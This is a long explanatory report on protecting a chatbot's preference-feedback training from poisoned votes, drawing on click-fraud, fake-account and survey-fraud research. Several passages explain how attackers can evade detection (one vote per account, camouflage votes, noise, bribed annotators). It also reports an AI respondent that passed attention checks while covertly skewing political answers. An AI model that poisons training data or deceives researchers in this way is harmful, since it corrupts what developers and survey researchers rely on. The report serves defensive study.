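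These results apply only to fraud that Alibaba already knew how to recognise. Its existing detection models supplied some of the labels, which people then checked. If both mistook a skilled attack for genuine clicks, the test would have counted the classifier as correct for making the same mistake.

The classifier would also be less precise on Fern's votes, where fakes are much rarer. In the Alibaba test, it wrongly flagged about 0.13% of genuine clicks. With the same error rates, it would catch about 26 of the seller's 30 fake votes and wrongly flag about 76 of the 60,000 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged votes would be honest. Leaving the flagged votes out of training would do little harm, but closing the accounts that cast them would punish far more honest users than fake ones.

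Filters in live use can remove a lot of honest activity. *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) reports a seven-day test of a system that blocks suspicious advertising traffic. The click-fraud rate fell by 3.59%, but total clicks fell by 3.78% and daily users by 4.11%. If the fraud rate was the share of clicks that were fraudulent and started at 10%, as on Alibaba, only about a fifth of the lost clicks were fraudulent.

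The researchers considered this acceptable because the number of users who became customers fell by only 0.72%. An advertiser loses little by excluding people who would never have bought anything, but a chatbot developer has no such reason to ignore casual users, whose preferences may differ from those of the people who remain.

Large language models can now help reviewers find suspicious records. Bjorke (2025), in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, reports that Google used them to analyse apps, web pages and ad placements, and that invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ads fell by 40%. The figure comes from Google's internal data and covers only that kind of invalid traffic. In AI feedback training, a language model could read every prompt, which human reviewers would not have time to do, and flag those that dictate the answer. It would be less useful against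 a seller who asks an ordinary question about headphones and votes for an ordinary answer.

### Removing records or distrusting accounts

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) is the closest study on chatbots. It tested whether software could learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. The users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained a small language model to make the same judgement.

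Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten from each simulated user. Half of the users were trolls, and the ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers tested the trained model on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

To find suspicious records, they divided the data into several parts. They trained a model on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this until every record had a prediction. They compared several ways of using the predictions:

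- Remove each record whose label disagrees with the prediction.
- Remove all of a user's records if too many of them disagree.
- Remove the worst users completely, then remove individual records from everyone else.
- Give each record a score that also depends on the user's other records, and remove those with low scores.

The formula for the last method is

score = α × (trust in this record) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other records),

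where trust is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, and α sets how much the record itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.4. If the user's other records average 0.9, the score is 0.65. If they average 0.3, it is 0.35. With a cutoff of 0.5, the developer would keep the first user's label and remove the second user's.

The table shows the trained model's error rate, for which random guessing would give 50%.

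| Method | No trolls | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls label mostly at random | Trolls label only disguised unsafe messages, always as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove records | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users, then records | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Score records partly by user | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

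Ju and colleagues conclude that filters should take the user into account, but removing whole users worked less well than removing individual records (23% error versus 19%). The researchers think removing whole users was too severe because even trolls supplied some correct labels. Combining the two methods reduced the error to 12%, fairly close to the 8% that perfect removal achieved.

The study doesn't show clearly how many honest records each method discarded. According to its table, the scoring method caught 95% of the ordinary trolls' false labels, more than any other filter, but according to the text, it identified fewer trolls than the others.

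The last and most worrying type of troll submitted only unsafe messages without obvious warning signs, such as swear words, and labelled them all safe. Every method that removed records or users gave worse results than no filtering. The researchers suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the model making the predictions had no examples that contradicted the trolls' labels.

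A campaign for a new headphone brand could create the same problem. If nearly all the votes on the brand come from the seller, a model trained on the other votes will predict that people like it. The filter will then keep the fake votes and may remove the few honest votes against the brand.

Filtering was also probably easier in the experiment than it would be in a real feedback pipeline, because each user supplied about ten labels and the messages had agreed correct labels. Real feedback often has no correct answer, since two people can honestly prefer different headphones. However, half of the users in the experiment were trolls, which is far more than a developer would expect.

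Ju and colleagues then tried two of the methods on 527 messages from users of BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. Scoring messages partly by user again worked better than judging each one separately. But the goal was to detect rude, irrelevant or otherwise poor messages, not false votes, so the result only modestly supports using the method on feedback.

An account's history is useful only if it contains enough votes. Suppose honest users disagree with the reward model 27% of the time, the rate at which OpenAI's contractors disagreed with one another. If the developer distrusts every account that disagrees with the model on more than half of its votes, it will wrongly distrust about 3% of honest users with ten votes, 18% of those with three votes, and 27% of those with one.

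Most users vote rarely, so a developer should require more evidence before distrusting an account with a short history. The headphone seller can exploit this by casting one vote from each of 30 accounts. A filter that examines those accounts one at a time can barely distinguish them from 30 honest users who like the same brand.

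## Finding accounts that act together

The headphone seller's 30 accounts look less ordinary as a group than individually. They all favour the same brand, probably within a few days, and perhaps from the same few internet connections. A developer can see this only by comparing accounts, as advertising and social networks now do.

### Comparing accounts by target and time

The developer first lists which accounts acted on which targets. A target might be a page that users can like on Facebook or, on Fern, a question about headphones together with the brand the vote favoured. The developer then measures how much each pair of accounts overlaps in targets and timing, and picks out groups that overlap more than chance would explain.

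Suppose six accounts vote for answers recommending brand B, on four questions about headphones:

| Account | Under $100 | For running | For travel | For children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 20:05 | Wed 21:10 | Fri 19:30 | |
| 2 | Mon 20:20 | Wed 21:40 | Fri 19:50 | |
| 3 | Mon 20:40 | Wed 21:25 | | Thu 12:00 |
| 4 | | Wed 21:50 | Fri 20:10 | |
| 5 | Mon 20:30 | | | Sun 10:15 |
| 6 | | Wed 08:00 | Sat 14:00 | |

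Two votes match if they are on the same question and no more than an hour apart. The similarity of two accounts is then

matches / (votes by one account + votes by the other − matches).

Accounts 1 and 2 match three times, so their similarity is 3 / (3 + 3 − 3), or 1. Accounts 1 and 3 match twice and score 0.5. Accounts 1 and 5 match once and score 0.25. Account 6 matches no other account.

If the developer links every pair that scores at least 0.5, accounts 1 to 4 form a group. Accounts 3 and 4 score only 0.25 with each other, but both are linked to account 1. Grouping accounts through shared links is useful when an attacker uses different accounts for different questions, though a long chain of links can also join honest strangers.

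If 300 honest users all voted on the same three questions at random times in a 720-hour month, about 125 of the 44,850 possible pairs of users would vote within an hour of each other on any one question. The expected number of pairs that would do so on all three is only 0.001. Real votes bunch in the evenings, so both figures would be higher. Three matches between the same two accounts are therefore worth investigating, though a single match is almost no evidence of coordination.

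This is bad news for a developer facing the seller's 30 accounts, because accounts with one vote each can never match more than once.

### Facebook's searches for groups

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for detecting sold likes on Facebook. It searched for groups of at least n accounts that had liked at least m of the same pages, where the group's likes for each page all fell within the same short period. The period could differ from page to page, so waiting a few months between customers did not help a seller avoid detection.

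Checking every combination of accounts and pages would take far too long. CopyCatch instead started from a randomly chosen like, found other accounts that had liked the same page at around the same time, and looked for other pages they had in common. It then adjusted the pages and times to include as many accounts as possible. The researchers ran it on datasets of up to 10.4 billion likes.

An investigation of 22 of the groups the system caught in February 2013 found that all had produced likes by deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from malware, stolen passwords or trickery. A phone check at sign-up would have done little to stop those 17 groups, because they used real people's accounts.

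Facebook keeps its limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues gave 20 accounts, five pages and one week as an example. Under those limits, an attacker with 1,000 accounts could use all of them to like four pages at once. The attacker would have to keep every further page below 20 likes a week, or about three a day.

That would ruin a business selling likes to hundreds of customers but barely affect a headphone company promoting one product, which could use all its accounts on up to four targets without forming a detectable group. A developer could lower the minimum number of targets, but would then catch more honest users who happened to agree. Beutel and colleagues say CopyCatch rarely produces false positives because most users like very few of the many millions of pages. Chatbot users who vote on headphones have far fewer subjects and answers to choose from.

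SynchroTrap, a later Facebook system, used the similarity formula from the example above. It could also compare actions that people repeat, such as uploading photos, and match accounts by internet address instead of target. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reported that in August 2013 SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts, across five kinds of activity on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts as malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed most of them.

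The 99% is the share of flagged accounts that were malicious, so it doesn't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. Facebook achieved it partly by discarding small groups, because its security team had found that almost every account in a group of more than 200 was malicious. A campaign of 30 accounts, or even 100, would have been discarded before anyone looked at it.

An attacker with many accounts might try to escape detection by spreading out their actions. Cao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one target without matching too closely. If the developer divides the detection period into w windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them (rounding down). For a week of one-day windows, the limit is 35 accounts. For a week of one-hour windows, their example, it is about 10⁴⁹, which is too high to matter in practice.

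The economic argument is more convincing. Attackers pay for computers by the hour, and their customers want a set number of likes by a set date, so the accounts tend to act in bursts. A headphone seller running its own fake accounts can choose its own deadline, so those accounts may not act in bursts.

### Accounts that also behave normally

An attacker can hide a group by having its accounts also cast ordinary votes. Suppose ten of the seller's accounts each vote on the same six headphone questions, at about the same times. Any two of these accounts have a similarity of 1. If each account also casts 20 votes on recipes and homework, with no overlap between accounts, the similarity falls to 6 / (26 + 26 − 6), or 0.13.

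Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, proposed a score that this camouflage cannot lower. In its simplest form, the score of a group of accounts and targets is

links inside the group / (accounts in the group + targets in the group).

The ten accounts and six questions have 60 links between them, so they score 60 / 16, or 3.75. The recipe votes don't change the score because they go to targets outside the group. By comparison, 300 honest users who each vote on one of 40 questions score 300 / 340, or 0.88.

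To find high-scoring groups, FRAUDAR starts with every account and target in one group. At each step, it removes the account or target whose removal leaves the remaining group with the highest score. Once nothing is left, it returns the highest-scoring group from any step. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group scores at least half as much as the best possible one.

In a test on 1.47 billion follower links collected from Twitter in 2009, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of possible links existed. Most of the detected accounts had posted tweets showing that they used services for gaining followers, and Twitter had not caught them in the seven years after the data was collected.

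FRAUDAR works because fraudsters reuse accounts. If 30 accounts each cast one vote on the same question, the group scores 30 / 31. Even 1,000 such accounts would score less than 1, about the same as a crowd of honest users. Reuse is common where accounts are expensive, but a seller who can verify an account for a few cents has little reason to risk reusing one.

The developer can respond by linking accounts to other things an attacker reuses. If the 30 accounts also share an internet address and a block of phone numbers, the group has 90 links between its 30 accounts and the three shared items, and its score rises to 2.7. The seller would then have to spread the accounts over different connections and phone suppliers, which costs more than opening new accounts.

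### Clues from profit and timing

The ViceROI system helps ad networks detect click fraud from publishers' earnings instead of overlapping behaviour. Dave, Guha and Zhang, in *ViceROI*, reasoned that click fraud must earn a higher return than honest publishing, or nobody would take the risk. A network can therefore look for publishers that earn an abnormal amount per user. To avoid detection, fraudulent publishers would have to reduce their earnings per user to an honest publisher's level, which would leave them little reason to cheat.

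A high figure does not prove that a publisher is guilty. Guha told Tech World Corner (2013) that some of these publishers were victims themselves who had bought traffic through brokers without knowing where it came from. A professor at UC San Diego reported that a major ad network had adopted the approach with immediate results, but this report is weaker evidence than a measured catch rate.

Fern's developer cannot copy this directly, because it pays nobody for votes and the seller's profit appears in the seller's own financial records. The developer could look for brands that gain an unusual number of votes per voter, but it would miss a campaign that casts one vote per account. The underlying argument still applies, because a defence can succeed without catching the seller if staying hidden means casting too few votes to sell more headphones.

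Some malicious phone apps record their users' real clicks and replay them from other phones, so each click looks human. In *Clicktok*, Nagaraja and Shah (2019) reasoned that the gaps between a person's clicks are irregular enough that the same sequence of gaps should rarely occur twice.

Their software counts each device's clicks in five-minute intervals, then breaks the counts into a few timing patterns that add up to the original data. A pattern that keeps recurring is probably a copy. The software can also use these patterns to separate fake clicks from real ones on the same device.

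In tests that mixed real clicks from a university network with clicks from malicious software, this method caught about 81% of the fake clicks in slow, stealthy attacks. It wrongly flagged 110 clicks per 100,000. In a second version, the ad network planted its own pattern of clicks on a device and waited for malicious software to copy it. That raised the catch rate to 95%, with at most 30 false alarms per million.

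Most chatbot users vote too rarely for their timing to show a recognisable pattern. The idea could still help if an attacker replays whole conversations, because the messages and the pauses between them contain much more information than a vote. It would not help against 30 people typing their own questions.

### Hiding costs the attacker influence

An attacker can vary the accounts, times and wording, but the votes still have to favour the same thing, which leaves evidence of coordination even when no two accounts match.

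In the earlier example, 300 honest users a month compare two headphones, and 120 of them prefer B. The seller needs 60 fake votes to force a tie, which would raise B's monthly total from 120 to 180. Random variation typically moves that total by only about 11 votes either way. The developer would notice the jump even if the seller cast every vote at a different hour from a different country.

A smaller campaign is much harder to notice. Suppose the developer trains on five months of feedback, and the seller spreads 100 votes evenly over that time. B's monthly total rises from about 120 to 140. Chance alone would produce a total that high in about 4% of months, so a developer who flagged every such total among 1,000 similarly popular products would get about 40 false alarms a month. Over the full five months, the extra 100 votes would be too many to dismiss as chance, but a good review or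 a price cut could explain them just as well.

The seller gives up most of the effect in return. In those five months, honest users cast 1,500 votes, 600 of them for B. The 100 fake votes raise B's share from 40% to 44%, but B would need 300 to tie. If the developer trained on each month's votes separately, as Fern's developer does, each training run would include only 20 fake votes.

This trade-off doesn't protect a newly launched product, which has few honest votes to outweigh and no normal month for comparison. A successful launch would also produce a burst of votes.

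The count doesn't identify the fake votes, either. If B receives 180 votes instead of 120, the developer knows that something has changed but not which 60 votes to remove. To identify them, the developer needs links between accounts, or it can postpone training on the subject while it investigates.

### Fake participants that add noise

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) shows how a similarity defence can fail. The study simulated ten hospitals that jointly train a model to predict which patients will die in hospital. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates. An attacker who registers as several hospitals can outweigh the real ones.

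FoolsGold, one of the defences tested, compares the participants' past updates and gives less weight to those that are too similar. The table gives the final model's accuracy, measured as the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Fake participants | What they sent | Accuracy with FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.889 |
| 15 of 25 | Identical random updates | 0.888 |
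| 10 of 20 | The same random update plus a little independent noise | 0.893 |
| 5 of 15 | The same random update plus a lot of independent noise | 0.464 |
| 10 of 20 | Updates from training on reversed labels | 0.892 |

FoolsGold gave the identical fakes no weight, even when they outnumbered the real hospitals. Adding a lot of noise to the fakes made them less similar to one another than the real hospitals were, because the real hospitals had learned from similar patients. FoolsGold then reduced the real hospitals' weight, and sixteen rounds after the attack began, the five fakes had all the weight.

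FoolsGold worked in the test with reversed labels, which is the closest to poisoned feedback, because fakes that trained towards the same wrong goal produced similar updates. Tertulino and colleagues added noise only to the random updates, which were meant to wreck the model, so the noise didn't make them less effective. A seller who adds random votes still has to cast the votes for headphone B. The result is a reason to avoid any rule that treats similarity as proof of guilt, but it doesn't show that noise would hide a campaign with a specific goal.

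Checking credentials before admitting participants stopped all the fake participants, whatever they sent, but not real hospitals that reversed their own labels. Similarly, a phone check does not stop a bribed annotator.

### When the suspicious votes are most of the votes

Finding a group of accounts that act together can leave a developer with very little data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a system in which AI agents build public reputations so that strangers can decide whether to do business with them. The system runs on several blockchains, which are public ledgers of transactions. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another account.

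The researchers examined about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains, from the system's launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They traced the source of the first funds sent to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
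| Rated agents left with no rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, which had only 76 reviewers, about 45 flagged accounts had supplied nearly all of the ratings. Among agents that still had ratings after the suspicious ones were removed, the median agent lost 11 points on Ethereum and gained about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

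A shared source of funds is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because strangers who bought currency from the same exchange could share one. However, Xiong and colleagues also found large groups of linked accounts working through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of software than independent opinion.

Fern would suffer less from losing most of its votes on a subject, because a chatbot with no votes on headphones can still answer from the rest of its training, while an agent with no ratings has no reputation. The developer can therefore discard a suspicious group when few honest votes would go with it. But the developer also has less evidence, because it cannot see who paid for an account unless the user has a subscription. For free accounts, it has to rely on phone numbers, devices and internet addresses.

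### Honest groups that look coordinated

A teacher asks 30 students to compare two of Fern's answers about headphones as an exercise in judging sources. The students vote on the same question within the same hour from the school's internet address, and many opened their accounts that morning. A developer that links accounts by shared internet address as well as by target would group the students' accounts together.

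Shared internet addresses are common. Cao and colleagues found that a few addresses each served more than 100,000 active Facebook users a day. A developer that treats a shared address as proof that accounts are acting together would therefore remove the users of whole universities and mobile networks.

The votes themselves can help show whether accounts are acting together. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as you would expect if 84% of people preferred the same answer. If the students voted like the contractors, the chance that all 30 would choose that answer is about 0.5%. Thirty identical votes for headphone B would be suspicious, but a split of 25 to 5 would be normal.

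An attacker can imitate the split only by having some of its accounts vote against its own goal. If 25 of its 30 accounts vote for B and five vote against, the net effect is only 20 votes. But this test works only where reasonable people disagree, because a whole class may honestly reject an answer that contains broken code.

Speakers of a small language are at greater risk of being wrongly flagged than a school class, because they may look coordinated all the time. Suppose 200 people use Fern in Icelandic. They live in the same time zone, ask about the same shops and news, and may all reject answers that read like a bad translation. Compared with Fern's other users, they form a dense group with unusual preferences. If the developer removed their votes, Fern would lose nearly all its feedback in Icelandic, and the seller's accounts could more easily dominate what remained.

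The developer should compare these users with other Icelandic speakers, not with all users. It is normal for Icelandic speakers to vote in the evening and dislike clumsy grammar, but unusual for 30 new accounts to ask only about one brand. With so few users, the developer may not have enough data to be sure, so someone who reads Icelandic should look at the conversations before the developer discards the votes.

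## Checking feedback against known answers and later outcomes

A developer learns little from comparing accounts when each account has voted only once or when honest users look coordinated. It can also check votes against facts, either by planting questions whose answers it already knows or by waiting to see whether later events support the votes, as an advertiser checks whether clicks lead to sales. With either method, the developer judges a whole source, such as an annotator or a group of linked accounts, from a sample of its votes and doesn't have to decide whether each vote is honest.

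### Ads that no interested person should click

Haddadi (2010), in *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads*, proposed mixing test ads, called bluff ads, into ordinary ones. Some bluff ads reach the right audience but have text unrelated to its interests. Others have sensible text but appear to people at random, which helps catch software that fakes a user's interests to attract relevant ads. Honest people should rarely click on either kind, so the ad network can suspect anyone who often does. It would not charge advertisers for clicks on bluff ads.

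Haddadi tested the idea on Google's search pages for three weeks, with ads aimed at British women searching for travel to Asia. A travel ad received two clicks from 264 views, and a bluff ad about internet routing received none from 140. Haddadi considered this strong support for the idea, but the test had too few views and clicks to justify that conclusion. At the travel ad's click rate, 140 views would produce about one click on average, and no clicks about a third of the time.

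A network cannot show many bluff ads, because users would think it was bad at choosing ads. Fraudsters may also learn to recognise them. Haddadi worried that software could look up an ad's words and detect that they were irrelevant.

### How many tests expose a careless annotator

The equivalent in annotation is a gold question, a comparison where the developer already knows which answer is better. For example, a user asks for headphones under $100, and one response recommends a $90 pair while the other recommends a $300 pair. The developer mixes these questions into the ordinary work without marking them.

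If an annotator gets a share q of gold questions wrong, the chance of at least one error in n questions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Someone who clicks at random is wrong half the time, so they have a 97% chance of missing at least one of five questions with known answers. But honest people make mistakes too. If they get 5% of these questions wrong, 23% of them will make at least one error in five. The developer therefore has to allow some errors and ask more questions.

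The table shows how many questions it takes to catch a bad annotator 95% of the time while flagging at most 1% of honest ones.

| Share the bad annotator gets wrong | Questions needed if honest annotators make no errors | Questions needed if honest annotators get 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 13, flagging anyone with 4 errors |
| 20% | 14 | 69, flagging anyone with 9 errors |
| 10% | 29 | More than 400 |

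Each of Fern's contractors labels about 200 comparisons a month. If one in 20 is a gold question, the developer would have enough evidence against a random clicker in the second month, but would need until the seventh month for someone who gets a fifth of the answers wrong.

The test questions need clear answers. If honest annotators missed 27% of them, as often as OpenAI's contractors disagreed with each other, it would take about 70 questions to catch someone clicking at random.

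Gold questions work less well on the public. Most users vote too rarely to receive more than one or two, and each of the seller's 30 accounts, which votes only once, could receive at most one. To test ordinary users, the developer would also have to show some of them a deliberately bad answer to a real question, which is worse than showing them an irrelevant ad.

### Why a targeted attacker passes

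Suppose the headphone seller bribes one of Fern's contractors to favour brand B. Only 20 of the 10,000 comparisons each month concern headphones. If gold questions cover subjects in the same proportions, one in 500 will be about headphones. Even if the contractor got all of those wrong and everything else right, the developer would need about 1,500 gold questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, which would take more than 12 years at ten a month.

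The contractor can answer every gold question correctly and still falsify every label that matters to the seller. The contractor can vote against brand B when it costs three times the user's budget, then vote for it when both headphones are reasonable choices. The developer cannot use such a close comparison as a gold question, because it has no correct answer.

Gold questions about the target do restrict the attacker. If the developer plants comparisons in which brand B is clearly worse, the contractor must vote against B or risk exposure. A seller of decent headphones can accept this limit, since it may only need to win close comparisons, but someone promoting a dangerous product or a false claim needs votes for answers that are clearly worse.

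### AI can pass attention checks

Survey researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", to catch careless people and simple software. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passes them. The respondent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the program gave the model an invented age, income, education and home state, along with a record of its earlier answers. The program also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

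Westwood's AI respondent faced 20 attention checks 300 times each and failed ten of the 6,000 trials. One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and the AI respondent typed 17 every time. Researchers also try to expose AI by setting tasks that few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, but a model can decline, as Westwood's did in 97.7% of cases.

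In another experiment, Westwood's program behaved much like the bribed contractor. He told it to favour one political party but to report its party affiliation accurately. The mix of affiliations hardly changed, but the share choosing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97% when the program was told to favour Republicans, and fell to 1% when it was told to favour Democrats. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 such respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people.

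Attackers don't need a commercial model to pass attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a survey website they had built. The models passed both the text and image attention checks in every run. The page's code helped them by specifying the type of answer each question required and the available options. A developer's annotation page could have the same weakness.

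### How common AI respondents are

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study funded by the survey company Prolific. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from older software rather than modern AI.

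In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With 124 human surveys, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the few responses flagged at the 12 companies could all be mistakes. The trial also gives little evidence of whether the tool can catch AI respondents designed to evade it. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

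In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform that tracks accounts over time. An AI respondent would need a credible history, and its operator would have to avoid the checks for coordinated accounts. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the argument is sound. It means gold questions work best alongside the account comparisons that the seller with 30 accounts was trying to avoid.

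People who use AI to help with their answers are much more common than fully automated respondents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants in mid-2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI help in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they couldn't confirm this with certainty. This doesn't contradict Prolific's 16%, because Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer. Disabling copy and paste reduced data quality on Mechanical Turk, so a developer shouldn't assume that blocking AI will produce careful human answers.

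Organised human fraud also continues. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports evidence of a global industry of people who fill out surveys for money and trade account numbers on Facebook.

An AI respondent may leave evidence in its behaviour even when its text looks human. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than guessing against AI that imitated a whole respondent. A combination of several behavioural clues was 14 percentage points more likely than the best existing detector to rank an AI response as more suspicious than a human one. However, someone who knew about a clue could instruct the AI to avoid it.

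A preference label may be a single click, so it contains much less evidence than a survey. A developer could ask contractors to type a reason for each choice. This would give the developer text and keystrokes to examine, but would make labelling slower and more expensive.

Gold questions can still catch people who click at random, but they no longer show that a person is doing the work. An annotator who secretly lets an AI model choose the answers may pass every test while supplying labels that share the model's biases.

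### Checking clicks against sales

In advertising, a conversion is a purchase or other useful action that follows a click. None of Google's click filters used conversions in 2006. Tuzhilin thought they should, because a purchase is very good evidence that a click was valid.

Google's engineers had two main objections to using conversion data. It was sparse, because many advertisers chose not to share it. It also arrived late, because most conversions happened long after the click, when the filter had already classified it. Tuzhilin accepted that these problems limited the data's usefulness but still thought the filters should use what was available.

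Sales are most useful for judging a source that sends many clicks. Most honest clicks don't lead to a purchase, so one click without a sale doesn't indicate fraud. If 2% of honest clicks lead to a sale, a website that sends 100 honest clicks has a 13% chance of producing no sales. For 500 honest clicks, the chance is about one in 24,000.

In *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, Dave, Guha and Zhang used sales and a kind of bluff ad to estimate the share of fake clicks. The advertiser runs a normal ad and an otherwise identical one with nonsense text. Some visitors go straight to the advertiser's site, and others first have to wait or click again, which discourages uninterested people.

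Suppose 500 visitors from the normal ad get past the extra step and 20 of them buy something. The nonsense ad, shown equally often, sends 100 people past the same step. The advertiser assumes that 100 of the normal ad's 500 visitors weren't interested either, which leaves 400 genuine visitors, or 20 for each buyer. If 1,000 other visitors go straight to the site and 20 of them buy something, about 400 of their clicks are genuine and about 60% are fake.

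The method assumes that the extra step doesn't change how likely the remaining genuine visitors are to buy. It needs about 25 buyers for a reliable estimate, so a small advertiser may wait a long time for one. It also doesn't identify which clicks are fake.

### Paying less for clicks that rarely lead to sales

A network can use the same evidence to set prices. Suppose a blog sends 100 genuine clicks at $1 each, and two lead to sales. Its owner then adds 300 fake clicks, which lowers the share of clicks that lead to a sale from 2% to 0.5%. If the network cuts the price in proportion, to $0.25, the 400 clicks cost $100, the same as before. The owner earns nothing from the fake clicks, and the network doesn't have to identify them.

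Tuzhilin reported that Google was developing mechanisms to automatically lower what advertisers paid when certain patterns of invalid clicks appeared. Tuzhilin saw no strong evidence for some analysts' prediction in 2006 that payment per sale or other action would become the main model.

Pricing by results gives advertisers an incentive to cheat. Dave and colleagues point out that an advertiser could falsely report fraud to get a larger discount, which is one reason networks and advertisers don't combine their data.

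A developer doesn't pay for votes, but it could give less weight to sources whose votes rarely agree with later outcomes. If an attacker adds fake votes that fail that check, the source's weight falls and the attacker gains little from the extra votes. The source's honest votes lose weight too, just as the blog's genuine clicks lose value.

### Premium clicks

An ad network can give a higher value to clicks from people it has reason to trust, instead of looking for bad clicks. Juels, Stamm and Jakobsson proposed in *Combating Click Fraud via Premium Clicks* that shops vouch for their customers. For example, a shop might store a digital coupon in the browser of anyone who has spent at least $50. When that person clicks on an ad, the browser sends the coupon to the network. The network checks a code that only it and the shop can produce, and rejects the coupon if someone has used it too often.

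Marking good users with coupons works better than marking bad ones, because a fraudster can delete a bad mark from a browser but cannot create a valid coupon. However, malware can click from a trusted customer's computer. Haddadi also warned that an attacker could submit copies of a coupon from many infected computers. The ad network would then have to ignore the copies or stop trusting an honest customer. By 2010 nobody had adopted the system on a large scale, partly because it required advertisers and publishers to trust each other.

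Fern's developer could similarly give more weight to headphone votes from people who have bought headphones. If each account needed a $50 purchase, the seller would pay $1,500 for its 30 accounts instead of $7.80 for American phone numbers. But the seller could buy its own product. If it receives $35 of the $50 that a shop charges, each account costs it only $15, and it can resell the headphones. Purchases of other brands would be better evidence, but requiring them would exclude honest customers who own only brand B.

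### Outcomes that can check feedback

Some votes on a chatbot's answers also have a later outcome.

| What users vote on | Outcome that can check it | What the outcome can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | The code passes tests | Flaws that the tests don't cover |
| A mathematical answer | A program confirms the result | Whether the explanation is clear |
| A factual claim | A fact-checker confirms it from reliable sources | Claims too new or obscure to check |
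| A product recommendation | The user buys the product and keeps it | Whether another product would have been better |
| The style of a poem or the tone of a reply | None | |
| A moral or political value judgement | None | |

When attackers promote a false claim, checking it against later outcomes can catch what ordinary gold questions cannot. The false financial news in *LLM Hypnosis* would fail a fact check no matter how honestly the accounts voted on other subjects. The insecure code from the same experiment is harder to catch this way, because a program with that flaw can run normally and pass every test that doesn't look for it.

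Outcomes can also supply gold questions. If a user picks one of two programs and only one later passes its tests, the developer can mark the vote right or wrong. Attackers cannot easily recognise these questions, because they are part of ordinary use. But honest users often vote before running the code, so they will make more errors than on planted questions with obvious answers. The developer will therefore need more votes to judge an account.

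Google's objection that conversions arrive late matters less for Fern than for a company that retrains within hours. Sparse data is a serious problem for both, because a chatbot usually cannot see whether a user bought the headphones or whether code worked after the user copied it elsewhere.

Collecting more data on later outcomes would not settle matters of taste and value. If a user keeps brand B headphones for a year, that shows only that B was acceptable, not that the user should have preferred it to an equally good brand. A developer that relies heavily on outcomes would also neglect the qualities it collects human votes to measure, such as tone and style.

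### Faking the outcome

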